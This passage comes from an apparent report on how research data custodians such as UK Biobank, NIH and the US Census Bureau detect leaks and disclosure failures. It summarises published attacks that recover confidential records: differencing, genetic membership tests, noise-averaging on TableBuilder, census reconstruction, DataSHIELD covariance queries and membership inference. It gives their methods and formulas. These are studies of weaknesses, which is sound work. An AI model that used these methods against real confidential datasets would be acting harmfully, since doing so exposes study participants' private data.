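The Committee expected accidental uploads to stop once researchers no longer held downloaded data, because their code would have no records to "drag up". This is largely right for whole tables but less convincing for notebooks, because a researcher can display a few records on the platform, save the notebook and take it off the platform as her own work. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* warns that scripts written for the platform can carry participants' data into a repository. Moving the data onto the platform therefore solves the problem only if the planned output check also inspects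 code and notebooks.

### Scanning and the new rules

UK Biobank tightened its rules soon after the Guardian's report. It made training on code repositories compulsory on 31 March 2026. Researchers had until 30 April to search their old repositories for participants' data and register all their public code accounts with UK Biobank. From that date they also had to run new files through a tool before posting them on GitHub. The tool checks for suspicious files in both the current version of a project and its history.

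Registering accounts addresses a weakness that Rocher's tracker revealed. If UK Biobank knows which username belongs to which researcher, it can contact that researcher directly, and any unregistered account with participants' data deserves closer attention. Registration still depends on researchers declaring every account they hold.

UK Biobank also searches for leaks itself. Every day, its software checks GitHub, GitLab, Gitee, Zenodo and Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models and datasets) for anything related to UK Biobank. The software first quickly scans each file's full history for telltale patterns, such as the code numbers UK Biobank assigns to participants. AI agents then read the project's description, work out what the project does and examine its spreadsheets, notebooks, genetic files and images. The agents judge whether real records are exposed, and a person checks the result.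 If records are exposed, UK Biobank asks the researcher to remove the files or issues a legal notice.

The AI stage is useful because many repositories mention UK Biobank without containing any of its data. Some hold synthetic data, which researchers invent so that others can test their code. UK Biobank now tells researchers to label such data clearly and to avoid seven-digit participant numbers, which resemble its own. It also forbids them to make "synthetic" data by shuffling the participant numbers on real records, which would leave each person's medical history intact.

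UK Biobank claims that it identifies cases within 24 hours but has not published a test of that claim. A fair test would place realistic files in a sample of repositories and count how many the software found. The software would be most likely to miss repositories that never mention UK Biobank and tables stripped of participant numbers. Even a perfect daily scan would leave files online for some hours, long enough for another user or an automatic archive to copy them. The software searches public repositories, but SC Media reports that some researchers lost access because of data in private ones.

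The penalties now include permanent bans and legal action against institutions. UK Biobank has suspended a major US university, which it did not name, because one of the university's researchers was careless with the data. Suspending a whole university gives universities a reason to train their staff, but, like NIH's suspensions, it may also discourage researchers from reporting their own mistakes. If a researcher quietly deletes a file posted by mistake long ago, and someone had already copied it, UK Biobank will not find out.

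### Uploads of other custodians' data

There seems to be no comparable public tracker for any other custodian, so the 197 repositories counted for UK Biobank do not show that its users are more careless than other researchers. UK Biobank is unusually easy to study from outside because its data have a recognisable format, thousands of projects use them, and anyone can read the formal notices it has sent.

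Users of dbGaP, the NIH database, also hold their own copies of the data and write code for papers in the same kinds of journals. Yet the published list of 38 violations up to 2018 includes only a few cases in which users put restricted data on a website, and none involving a code repository. This may be partly because the list ends in 2018, and UK Biobank first found its data in a code repository in 2022. It may also be because UK Biobank searches for uploads, while NIH has relied mostly on researchers' reports. Searching GitHub for dbGaP files would help show whether uploads have gone undetected, and would cost far less than inspecting universities' computers.

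## Tests of whether approved outputs disclose confidential data

Results that pass an output check can still disclose something about a person. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who attacked statistics to see what they could recover, so it shows what is possible more than what has happened.

### Differencing and the rules against it

Suppose one table shows that the ten people in an office earn 40,000 on average, and a second shows that the nine who have worked there for more than a year earn 38,000 on average. The ten earn 400,000 in total and the nine earn 342,000, so the newcomer earns 58,000. Statisticians call this kind of disclosure differencing. It is hard to catch because the two tables may come from different researchers in different years.

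The simplest rule for checkers is a small-cell threshold, a minimum number of people behind every published figure. It blocks figures that directly describe one or two people, like the table cell with a single unemployed man in the invented heart attack study. A threshold of ten would block the average for nine people, but the same subtraction works with averages for 20 and 19 people. A threshold also fails when everyone in a large cell has the same diagnosis. If all 12 unemployed men in a town had heart attacks, the table reveals each man's diagnosis.

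Dominance rules deal with figures that mostly reflect one contributor, a common problem in business data. For example, five haulage firms in a town might have a combined turnover of 100 million, with 80 million from the largest, 15 million from the second largest and 5 million from the other three together. The second-largest firm can subtract its own turnover from the total and learn that the largest firm's is at most 85 million, which is within about 6% of the true figure. One version of the rule blocks the total unless the firms outside the top two have a combined turnover of at least 10% of the largest firm's. Here the three firms would need 8 million but have only 5 million, so the checker would refuse to release the total.

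Rounding makes differencing less precise. If the custodian rounds the two salary averages to the nearest thousand, they are still 40,000 and 38,000, but the newcomer could earn anything from 48,500 to 67,500. Larger groups give more protection: with 100 people and 99, the range would be almost 200,000 wide.

Ordinary summary statistics can also reveal every answer in a group. If three people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and a paper reports a mean of 4.33 and a standard deviation of 1.15, the answers must have been 3, 5 and 5. A minimum group size would normally block this result, but it would not block a mean of exactly 5 for ten people, which reveals that all ten answered 5. Checkers cannot work through such cases for every kind of statistic. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) refers to work by Derrick and colleagues that instead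 sorts statistics into classes and bases the checking on the class.

### Finding one person in pooled genetic data

Genetic studies often report how common each DNA variant is among their participants, at hundreds of thousands of points in the genome. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008) that someone who already has a person's genetic profile can use these figures to tell whether that person is among the participants. Geneticists had long assumed that nobody could pick out an individual this way, because each figure is an average over hundreds or thousands of people.

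Their method compares three numbers at each point. *Y* is the person's own frequency for one version of the DNA: 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether they have no copies, one or two. *M* is the frequency in the group, and *P* is the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The measure is

*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|,

which is positive when the person is closer to the group than to the reference population. The test averages *D* over all the points and compares the result with what chance would produce.

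A rough calculation shows why this works. At a point where both versions are equally common, a person with two copies of one version shifts its frequency in a study of *N* people by 0.5/*N*. Chance differences in who else took part shift it by about 0.5/√(2*N*). With 1,000 participants, the person's effect is 0.0005 and the noise is 0.011, so the effect can't be detected from a single point. Over *s* independent points, the effect exceeds the noise by a factor of √(2*s*/*N*), which is 10 for 50,000 points. In a study of 500,000 people, the factor for the same number of points is only 0.45, and the test fails.

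Homer and colleagues ran simulations with the genetic data of 1,423 people and then mixed real DNA in the laboratory. In the six mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified everyone who was present, with no false positives, even when each person of interest had contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, the test also flagged the contributors' parents and children, so an attacker could use a relative's DNA to detect a contributor.

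This test used physical mixtures, not tables or the output of a secure environment. Measurement noise made the attack harder than it would be on openly published frequency tables, so the risk from those tables is greater. Study membership is not always sensitive, but it reveals a person's diagnosis when everyone in the group has a particular disease.

NIH had been publishing such frequencies openly through dbGaP. In 2008 it moved all of them into controlled access as a temporary precaution against a theoretical attack, according to *Workshop on Sharing Aggregate Genomic Data* (2016), a summary by NIH's genome institute, NHGRI. After that, the frequencies were generally available only together with the participants' individual records, so a researcher who wanted only the frequencies had to apply for both and could then download both. As a result, more copies of individual records ended up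 on university computers.

The restriction was also incomplete, because journals went on publishing summary results, as NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) acknowledges. Those eight years were therefore an unintended test of whether published results led to disclosure. Participants in the 2016 workshop said that nobody had reported a privacy breach from the published results or identified any harm. Like NIH's assurances about violations, this covers only known cases. A better reason to worry less is that an attacker needs the target's genetic profile, which already reveals a good deal about the target's health. In 2019 NIH returned the summary results of most studies to open access, according to NHGRI's *GSR update FAQs*.

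### Averaging away the noise in TableBuilder

The Australian Bureau of Statistics runs TableBuilder, an online query service that lets people build their own tables of census counts without seeing the underlying records. A guest version with fewer variables required no registration, so the protection had to come almost entirely from the software.

The software adds a small random number, within fixed limits, to each count and replaces very low counts with zero. When two queries cover exactly the same people, it adds the same random number to both counts, so a user cannot average out the noise by repeating a query.

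In *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, Asghar and Kaafar (2019) found a way around this last defence by asking different questions with the same true answer. For example, the number of 25-year-olds in a suburb equals the men plus the women of that age, and also those born in Australia plus those born elsewhere. Each group contains different people and so gets its own noise, which makes each sum a fresh estimate of the same number.

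If the noise lies between −2 and +2, a sum of two answers has a typical error of 2. The average of 200 such sums, which take 400 queries, has a typical error of 0.14. Because the true count is a whole number, rounding this average gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on a synthetic dataset through a programming interface to the same algorithm. When the noise was at most 2, they recovered the true counts for every value of a column with more than 107 values, using 400 queries per value, or around 43,000 in total. They also worked out larger counts and used subtraction to recover the low counts that the software had replaced with zero. An attacker who did not know the limits of the noise could discover them. For limits up to 10, this took at most 1,000 queries and succeeded about 90% of the time.

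Asghar and Kaafar did not attack the real census data, partly for ethical reasons. TableBuilder had no programming interface at the time, so a real attacker would have had to write scripts that imitated a person using the website. They therefore showed a weakness in the algorithm of a live service, but there is no recorded disclosure from the service. They concluded that the best remedy was to add more noise as users ask more questions, and cited an informal law of the field that "overly accurate estimates of too many statistics completely destroys privacy".

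### The reconstruction of the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau has tested that law on a far larger scale, using its own published tables. For the 2010 census, it protected the responses of 308.7 million people mainly by swapping some households' records between places. It considered the swapped file too risky to publish and instead offered researchers a 10% sample that identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Yet the Bureau also published more than 150 billion statistics calculated from the full swapped file, many of them for census blocks, which can have a single resident.

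In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone could reconstruct the confidential records from the published tables. In the easiest cases, anyone can do it by hand. One table shows that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident, who was white. Another shows that the resident was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic. Combining the three tables gives his complete record, which no single table contains.

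Reconstructing larger blocks requires a computer. Each published count is a sum over the unknown records, so the tables form a system of equations with whole-number solutions, which standard software can solve. The team used 34 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Those tables contain about 5 billion independent statistics for populated areas, or 16 per person in the country.

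Different sets of records can produce the same tables, so a solution may be wrong. The team calculated, for each block, how far any two solutions could differ. In 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one solution if ages were grouped into 38 bands. An attacker could establish this from public data alone and would then know that the records matched the Bureau's swapped file exactly. When the team left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people living in blocks with only one solution fell to 83 million. Each additional table can therefore make earlier ones more revealing.

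The team attached names by linking the reconstructed records to commercial databases from around 2010, which listed people's names, addresses, sex and birth dates. They compared the race and ethnicity in each linked record with the person's real census response. As a baseline, they also guessed race and ethnicity in two ways from the make-up of the block. The table shows how often each method was right when it produced a match. The "most vulnerable" people differed from their block's most common race and ethnicity, were the only person of their sex and age band there, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction.

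| Method of inferring race and ethnicity | All people matched | Most vulnerable people matched |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guessing the most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guessing in proportion to the answers in the block | 39.9% | 20.9% |

Critics had focused on overall results like those in the middle column. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected to an earlier version of the work because the Bureau had not compared its matches with those expected by chance. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* made a similar point by guessing that each person belonged to the block's majority group. It called this a "non-attack", since the census is supposed to show what neighbourhoods are like. The Bureau's own figures support the critics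 on this point, because guessing the most common answer did slightly better than the reconstruction across everyone matched.

Abowd and colleagues replied that a disclosure is an inference about a person that an attacker could not have made if that person had been left out of the data. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves as white alone, so anyone could guess that a particular resident is white just as confidently if she had never filled in the form. But suppose a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident. Guessing "white" for everyone would be right for nine of them but wrong for the Asian resident. If an attacker correctly infers that resident's race from the tables, it can only be because the tables include that resident's response. On this definition, the right-hand column is strong evidence of disclosure, and the critics' comparison with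 guesswork does not refute it.

Muralidhar (2022) objected on different grounds in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would assign different identities. The calculation of how far solutions can differ rules this out for the 97 million people in blocks with one solution, but only when ages are grouped into bands. The reconstructed records agreed with people's actual responses 46.6% of the time on exact age, compared with 91.9% when ages were in bands.

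The problem is also smaller than the Bureau's summary suggests. The vulnerable group contains 3.4 million people, which *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) puts at about 1% of the population, but the paper's abstract refers to correct inferences about all of them. Even an attacker with names, addresses and ages as accurate as the census's own would have found a match for 2.4 million of them and been right about 2.3 million. With the commercial databases, the number of correct inferences was 560,000.

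The 95.4% is also limited to people whose block was correct in the commercial databases, because the team could not classify the others. A real attacker would not know which addresses were wrong, and only 37% of the commercial records agreed with a census response on the person's identity, block, sex and age band. The attack would work much better for someone with good information about a few people, such as a landlord or an employer, than for someone applying it to the whole country.

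The attack was a simulation by the Bureau and its collaborators, and Abowd and colleagues needed the confidential responses to measure its accuracy. The attack revealed only race and ethnicity. They argue that more tables could have exposed facts that people care more about, such as a same-sex marriage or a child's adoption, but they did not test this.

For 2020, the Bureau adopted differential privacy, a mathematical framework for adding random noise so that the published figures depend very little on whether any one person is included. When the team applied the new system to the 2010 data, accuracy for the most vulnerable people fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, about the same as guessing in proportion. Swapping half of all households still left accuracy at 76.4%.

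Research data centres release far fewer figures than a census. A project that exports 20 tables gives an attacker far fewer than 16 statistics for every person in the country. However, if a centre approves thousands of outputs from the same file, an attacker could combine them as equations in one system, even if each checker sees only a few of them.

### Recovering records through DataSHIELD

DataSHIELD lets analysts study records held by several hospitals without moving them. The analyst sends commands to each hospital's server, which runs them and returns summary results. *DataSHIELD*, a paper on the system's disclosure controls, describes this as taking the "analysis to the data". Like TableBuilder, DataSHIELD is a query service, but it offers much more powerful statistics.

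The system allows only approved functions and blocks requests that cover too few people. In version 6.2.0, an average had to cover more than three people, and a covariance, a measure of how two variables move together, had to cover more than six. If a variable had only two values, each had to occur at least three times.

*Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* (Huth, Arruda and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could recover the records using only approved functions. The attacker can upload a column of chosen numbers and request its covariance with a confidential variable. The rule on two-valued variables blocks a column with a 1 for one patient and 0 for everyone else, which would reveal that patient's value. The attacker therefore uploads random numbers, which pass every check.

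For *n* patients with confidential values *x*, and an uploaded column *y*, the covariance is

Cov(*x*, *y*) = (Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ − *n* × mean(*x*) × mean(*y*)) / (*n* − 1).

The attacker knows everything in this equation except the *n* values of *x*. Each column gives one equation, so *n* suitable columns give enough equations to solve for every patient's value. Huth and colleagues tested this on 250 synthetic patients from a DataSHIELD tutorial and recovered their body mass index to within two trillionths. Adding random noise to the answers only slowed the attack, because the attacker could repeat the procedure and average the results.

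They also showed that the same attack was possible in other systems for analysing data held in several places, including TensorFlow Federated. Those systems let users write their own functions, so a custodian is supposed to review the code before it runs on real data. In DataSHIELD, the functions had already been approved, and the data owner had no chance to review the analyst's commands before they ran. A custodian that read its logs might notice 250 uploads of random numbers, but only afterwards. Refusing all uploads would stop the attack, but also some legitimate methods that fit a model over many rounds and must send numbers back to the servers.

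Huth and colleagues attacked a real system using invented patient data, so this is another demonstrated weakness rather than a known disclosure. The weakness is relevant to the proposal that UK Biobank have researchers send code to the data, because a user who can run enough precise queries may be able to rebuild a table without opening it.

### The reliability of output checkers

None of these four tests used outputs that a research data centre's checkers had approved. They show what a skilled attacker can do with certain kinds of statistics, but not how often checkers approve a table they should have refused.

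Measuring how often human checkers make mistakes would need an experiment. A custodian could slip tables with known disclosures into the ordinary queue and count how many the checkers passed. It could also give the same outputs to two checkers separately and see how often they agreed. Refusing safe tables matters too, because it delays research and encourages people to look for ways round the check. NIH's violation counts, NHS Digital's audits and the investigation at UK Biobank included no such experiment, so they provide no error rate for human checkers.

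Even good checkers could let through a noticeable number of disclosures. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service handles 20,000 outputs a year, one in 100 is disclosive, and checkers miss one in ten of those. The service would then release 20 disclosive outputs a year. Checking also requires many staff at scale. UK Biobank estimated that it would need more than 80 full-time checkers. Its platform is very large, but the estimate shows why custodians want to automate the work.

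The best-documented attempt in Britain is SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs). Its software runs disclosure checks automatically. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* describes how researchers can then remove unwanted outputs before submitting the rest for review. This should save checkers time, because researchers can see and fix problems before review.

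Public Health Scotland's data service, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink in England and the SAIL Databank in Wales are among the organisations deploying SACRO. Their adoption is evidence that people who run these services find it useful, but it doesn't show that SACRO catches more disclosures than a person would. Software has the advantage of applying a threshold the same way to every table. It will still miss differencing between two projects unless someone gives it the earlier outputs to compare. The SACRO team also found that custodians' rules for secondary checks were often unclear or incomplete, and programmers can't automate checks whose rules are unwritten.

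### Trained models as outputs

The usual checks do not suit machine learning models trained on confidential records, as *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) explains. A model file may be very large and unintelligible to a human reader, and a malicious user could hide records in it.

An honest user can also export records without realising it. A support vector machine, a common type of model that sorts cases into two classes, has to store some of its training records to work. Anyone who receives the saved file therefore receives those records too, without needing a clever attack. On the ladder of failure, this would be an exposure as well as a statistical disclosure.

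Other models store no records, but those that fit their training data too closely often make more confident predictions about people in that data than about other people. Membership inference uses this difference to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Homer and colleagues investigated much the same question for pooled DNA. In the version studied in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), the attacker only submits records to the model and looks at its answers.

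Specialists disagree about how serious a threat membership inference is. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that it seldom reveals a confidential fact with certainty. If the training data are a sample of the population, the target can plausibly deny being included, because the person in the data may be someone else with the same characteristics. An attack on data that cover the whole population, such as a census, reveals nothing new because everyone already knows that the target is included.

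This is a version of the imaginary insurer's reply about John Doe, and it is just as weak when the records are detailed. The argument is also less persuasive when membership in the training data is itself confidential. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) gives the example of a model built from people with a certain medical condition. The critical review's argument works best for a model trained on a broad sample of patients, where learning that someone was included reveals little about them. A custodian could reasonably treat the two kinds of model differently.

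Kavianpour and colleagues found that British TREs lacked the understanding and tools to check machine learning outputs, according to *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025). The regulator's advice was too general to make up for this. Refusing to release any models would be safe, but other scientists could then not reproduce the research.

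The 2025 paper proposes a way to assess models built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 60 and whether they smoke. If it keeps splitting until each branch contains one person, it amounts to a table whose cells each have a count of one. Staff can apply something like the familiar threshold to those counts, but neural networks have no such cells to count.

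A TRE could also keep a model inside and let outsiders query it. They would then have no model file from which to extract stored records, but they could still attempt membership inference, which requires only the model's answers.

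## How many failures go undetected or unreported

A custodian's count includes only the failures that someone noticed and reported. How much a low count proves therefore depends on how people discovered those failures and how many similar ones they would have missed.

### How the known failures came to light

The table lists the ways the failures described so far became known. A custodian controls a detection method if it can decide how often to use it and where to look.

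| How the failure came to light | Example | Did the custodian control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report by the user responsible | A dbGaP user told NIH about restricted data on a sharing website | No |
| Review of renewals and final reports | NIH's committees checked whether research had stayed within its approved purpose | Yes |
| Whistleblower | Some of the 40 violations NIH confirmed after July 2018 | No |
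| Check of the custodian's own systems | NIH found human DNA in open files of microbial data | Yes |
| Audit of users | NHS Digital found shared logins at GSK's contractor | Yes |
| Audit by another public body | HHS OIG found weak limits on users' access in All of Us | No |
| Anonymous tip | A researcher told UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu | No |
| Journalist | The Guardian found a volunteer's hospital diagnoses in a leaked file | No |
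| Custodian's scan of public websites | UK Biobank found participants' records on GitHub | Yes |
| Outside scan | A commenter on Hacker News claimed to have found another repository in five minutes | No |

The custodians mostly checked their own computers, users' paperwork and public websites. NHS Digital's audits also examined recipients' systems. Otherwise, a copy on a private computer usually became known only if its holder, a colleague or a stranger reported it.

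UK Biobank also relies on paperwork. It compares researchers' publications with their approved plans and requires every institution to declare once a year that it is complying with its contract. An annual declaration cannot reveal a borrowed password in the week someone uses it, although UK Biobank calls these declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight. An institution that does not know about the borrowing can also sign in good faith.

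Detection that relies on tips can easily fail. UK Biobank found two of the three suspect Xianyu listings itself, but only after a single email prompted it to search the site.

Someone also has to check whether a suspected failure is real. UK Biobank's monitoring company obtained five datasets linked to listings on Xianyu, and four contained only summary statistics that anyone could download. Counting every suspicious listing as a disclosure would have greatly overstated the leak.

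The independent risk expert who advised UK Biobank's Oversight Committee warned that it is hard to build monitoring that detects exposed data with high confidence. The expert wanted UK Biobank to define what its monitoring covers and how much assurance it gives. Publishing a measured detection rate would meet much of that request, but neither UK Biobank nor NIH appears to have done so.

### What a low count can prove

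The basic relationship is simple:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate.

NIH learned of 38 violations in 42,292 approved requests, an observed rate of 0.09%. The true rate was 0.18% if NIH learned of half of all violations, 0.9% if it learned of one in ten, and 9% if it learned of one in 100. These detection rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real one.

Chance creates far less uncertainty than the possibility of undetected violations. If violations occur independently, a count of 38 is compatible with an expected number between about 27 and 52, which puts the observed rate between 0.06% and 0.12%. More years of the same kind of reporting would not reduce the uncertainty about detection.

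A single detection rate is also too simple, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. Suppose a custodian knows of 30 violations that are visible in publications and ten that involve copies on users' computers. If it notices 75% of the first kind and 5% of the second, the true numbers are 40 and 200. Violations involving copies make up a quarter of the known cases but five-sixths of the total. A custodian that planned its training around the known cases would focus on publications and give too little attention to copies.

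Dividing the number of detected failures by the detection rate can't adjust for undetected ones when the count is zero, because the result is still zero. Statisticians instead ask how high the true rate could be before a count of zero became implausible. If each of *n* projects has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A custodian with no failures in 1,000 projects can claim that the true rate is probably below 0.3%, provided it would have noticed every failure.

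If each project has a probability *p* of failure and the regime notices only a share *d* of failures, the probability that a project produces a *known* failure is *pd*. With no known failures in *n* projects, the upper bound on *p* is then about 3/(*nd*). At a detection rate of 20%, zero known failures in 1,000 projects is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%, or 15 failed projects. For the 12 requests to the CDC's statistical office, the exact bound was 22%, assuming perfect detection. The rule of three gives 25% because it is less accurate for small numbers. If the office would have noticed only half of all incidents, the exact bound doubles to 44%.

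A custodian with a clean record can lower the bound by running more projects or improving its detection. But if it cannot detect a certain kind of failure, *d* is zero for that kind and there is no bound, however many projects it runs.

The rule of three assumes that projects fail independently. That is doubtful when they share a platform, because one flaw can affect every project at once. UK Biobank's platform ran for years without a publicly known sale of participants' records, even though thousands of projects had the same gap in their export controls. Each additional project without a known failure was therefore weaker evidence of safety than the rule implies.

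### The claim of fewer than one in 500,000

UK Biobank reports that it knows of no participant re-identified without their cooperation, and adds in brackets "<1 in 500,000 over a period of 14 years". It may well know of none, but the evidence does not support turning that into a rate.

Participants are the wrong unit for bounding the rate of re-identification in UK Biobank. The rule of three would put the bound at three in 500,000, or about one in 167,000, but only if UK Biobank would have noticed every case and each participant counted as an independent trial. Re-identification happens when someone tries to match a record to a person, and most participants may never have been targeted. The cases also would not be independent, because one person with a leaked file and a list of names could try thousands of matches in an afternoon.

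Projects would be a better unit for estimating how often data users misbehave. UK Biobank supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. With no re-identifications on record, the upper bound would be 0.075% of projects if detection were perfect. If only 1% of re-identifications were detected, it would be 7.5%, or 300 projects.

Participants worry most about how easily someone could find them, which is best measured by the share of re-identification attempts that succeed. The only well-documented attempt, by the Guardian, succeeded. At the same 95% level, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above 5%. Even a single attempt is better evidence of how difficult re-identification is than 14 years without a report, because nobody counted the attempts made in those years.

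UK Biobank also has almost no way to notice when someone re-identifies a participant. A researcher can recognise a neighbour in the data, or an insurer can match a record to a customer, without sending anything back to UK Biobank. Its contract forbids attempts at re-identification, so the person responsible has a reason to keep quiet, and the participant may never find out.

If UK Biobank would hear of a share *d* of re-identifications, a count of zero is compatible with up to about 3/*d* of them. That is up to 30 participants if it would hear of one in ten, and up to 3,000 if it would hear of one in 1,000. It is quite possible that nobody has been re-identified, but the reason for thinking so would have to come from how hard re-identification is and how few people would want to try it.

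The Oversight Committee was more cautious in its recommendations. It found a "lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on re-identification, and called for a statistical analysis that considers rare diseases, remote postcodes, participants' social media habits and the latest AI models. The call for this analysis suggests that the custodian did not already know the risk to be below one in 500,000.

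### Estimating the unseen total from two searches

Two people who search for failures independently can use the overlap in what they find to estimate some of the failures they both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose UK Biobank searches GitHub and finds 60 repositories with participants' records. An outside researcher who doesn't know the results searches too and finds 40, of which 20 are also on UK Biobank's list. The outsider found 20 of the 60 repositories that UK Biobank had found, or one-third. If the outsider was equally likely to find the others, the 40 are about one-third of the total, which is therefore 120. In general,

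estimated total = (first count × second count) / number found by both.

Together the two searches found 80 different repositories out of an estimated 120, so both missed about 40. UK Biobank detected 60 of the 120, or 50%. The overlap between the searches could easily have been 15 or 25 by chance, so the total could be from about 95 to 160.

The method gives too low a total if both searches miss the same things. Suppose 100 repositories mention UK Biobank by name and another 200 contain its data without mentioning it. If two people both search for the name, and one finds 60 repositories and the other finds 40, with 24 in common, the formula gives a total of 100, which leaves out the 200 that don't mention the name. If instead one person searches mainly GitHub and the other mainly Gitee, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give too high a total.

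Rocher's tracker cannot serve as the second search because it lists UK Biobank's own takedown notices. Someone would have to search independently, preferably for patterns in the data as well as for UK Biobank's name. UK Biobank could then compare the results with its own list.

This would work for files on public websites but would be much harder for copies on private computers, which outsiders cannot search. For those, a custodian could compare random audits with users' own reports. However, users may report the same problems that an auditor would easily find, which would make the estimate too low.

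### What custodians must report

Even a failure the custodian notices may never become public. Under the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must tell the affected people only if the risk to them is high. It must keep a record of every breach for the regulator to inspect, but need not publish that record.

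These duties leave out much of what a reader would need to judge a regime. Completing training late or publishing early breaks the terms of access but is not normally a personal data breach. The organisation is the first to judge how risky a breach is. If it considers the leaked data anonymous, it may conclude that the law does not apply. The dispute over what "de-identified" means therefore also affects how many breaches the regulator hears about.

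UK Biobank notified the ICO three days after the anonymous tip, within the deadline. It reported the incident to the Charity Commission on 24 April, to its research ethics committee on 28 April and to the Human Tissue Authority on 29 April, all after the minister had told Parliament. Its staff had begun preparing messages to participants on 16 April, so it was not planning to keep the sale secret. But the public learned of the sale because the minister decided to tell Parliament. If a leak had been smaller and UK Biobank had not needed ministers' help, only UK Biobank and the regulator might have known about it.

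American health privacy rules cover even less of this research. They apply to bodies such as health insurers and most health care providers but, GAO notes, not to NIH. Data that meet the rules' standard for de-identification are also exempt. NIH therefore relies on the 24-hour reporting rule in its contracts with users. COGR (2024), a summary of the updated policy by an association of research universities, describes the same deadline for developers with access to restricted data, who must also send a fuller report within three business days. All of these deadlines run from when someone notices the incident.

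None of these duties produces a regular public count, and NIH's figures after July 2018 came out only because Congress had ordered a review. The draft policy that NIH (2025) released for comment cites GAO's call for active monitoring. It would require repositories outside NIH's own system to review requests, verify applicants' identities, restrict access from certain countries and meet a security standard, but its minimum standards do not include auditing users or publishing violations.

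Custodians also have no shared public register in which to record failures in the same units. When UK Biobank saw that sellers on Xianyu also mentioned the China Kadoorie Biobank, Finland's FinnGen and All of Us, it had to contact each of them directly. A register could record the type of failure, the number of people affected, how it was discovered and how long it had lasted. Even without naming institutions, it would let outsiders see whether most failures are discovered through tips or monitoring. Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue more generally that custodians owe the public an account of what happens after they grant access.

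A custodian that reports its failures when others do not faces scrutiny that the others avoid. In the month after the minister's statement, participants contacted UK Biobank 1,716 times about the incident, and by 1 May its staff had logged more than 80 pieces of press coverage. But part of the reaction was due to how the news broke. UK Biobank found that the timing of its messages was the main cause of participants' dissatisfaction, and that those who first heard from the media were shocked. The tone of participants' responses improved once UK Biobank wrote to them. This is UK Biobank's own reading of the correspondence, but it suggests that early disclosure may harm custodians less than they fear.

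### Penalties and the decision to report

Users also decide whether to report failures, and custodians' penalties affect that decision. *Breaches policy and procedures* (2015) sets out the rules of the Administrative Data Research Network (ADRN), a British partnership of universities, government departments and statistical bodies that gave researchers access to linked government records.

Researchers, their employers and ADRN's staff all had to report a security problem as soon as they suspected one. Within 24 hours, a security manager would suspend everyone on the affected project and on any other project that shared a member with it. The manager then assessed whether a breach had occurred, and the suspensions ended if none had. Otherwise, an investigation followed within 72 hours, and a committee was meant to decide on penalties within another 48.

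The penalties ran from an official warning to a permanent ban from ADRN, from other data services and from research funding. Some of the ranges for a first offence were very wide:

| Offence | Lightest penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious breach of security procedures | Official warning | Two-year suspension |
| Data breach that ADRN had contained | Suspension until retraining | Permanent ban from ADRN, and 12 months from other data services |
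| Data breach that ADRN had not contained | Six-month suspension | Permanent ban from ADRN, other data services and listed funders |
| False information on an application | Permanent ban from ADRN, and 12 months from other data services | Permanent ban from ADRN, other data services and listed funders |

The committee considered how sensitive the data were, whether the researcher had acted deliberately, how much harm a breach could do, whether the penalty would have any effect and whether the researcher seemed contrite. The policy did not list self-reporting as a reason for a lighter penalty. The committee might have treated an early report as a sign of contrition, but a researcher could not count on that.

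A researcher who accidentally releases data, and knows that nobody else has noticed, faces at least six months' suspension if she reports it, and her colleagues lose access at once. If she says nothing and ADRN finds out, she might face a permanent ban, which she considers as bad as losing ten years of work. On these invented figures, she loses less on average by staying silent if the chance of discovery is below six months in 120, or 5%. If the penalty for a prompt report were two weeks of retraining, she would lose less by staying silent only if the chance of discovery were below about 0.4%. Many researchers would report anyway out of conscience, but a custodian shouldn't penalise honest reporting so heavily.

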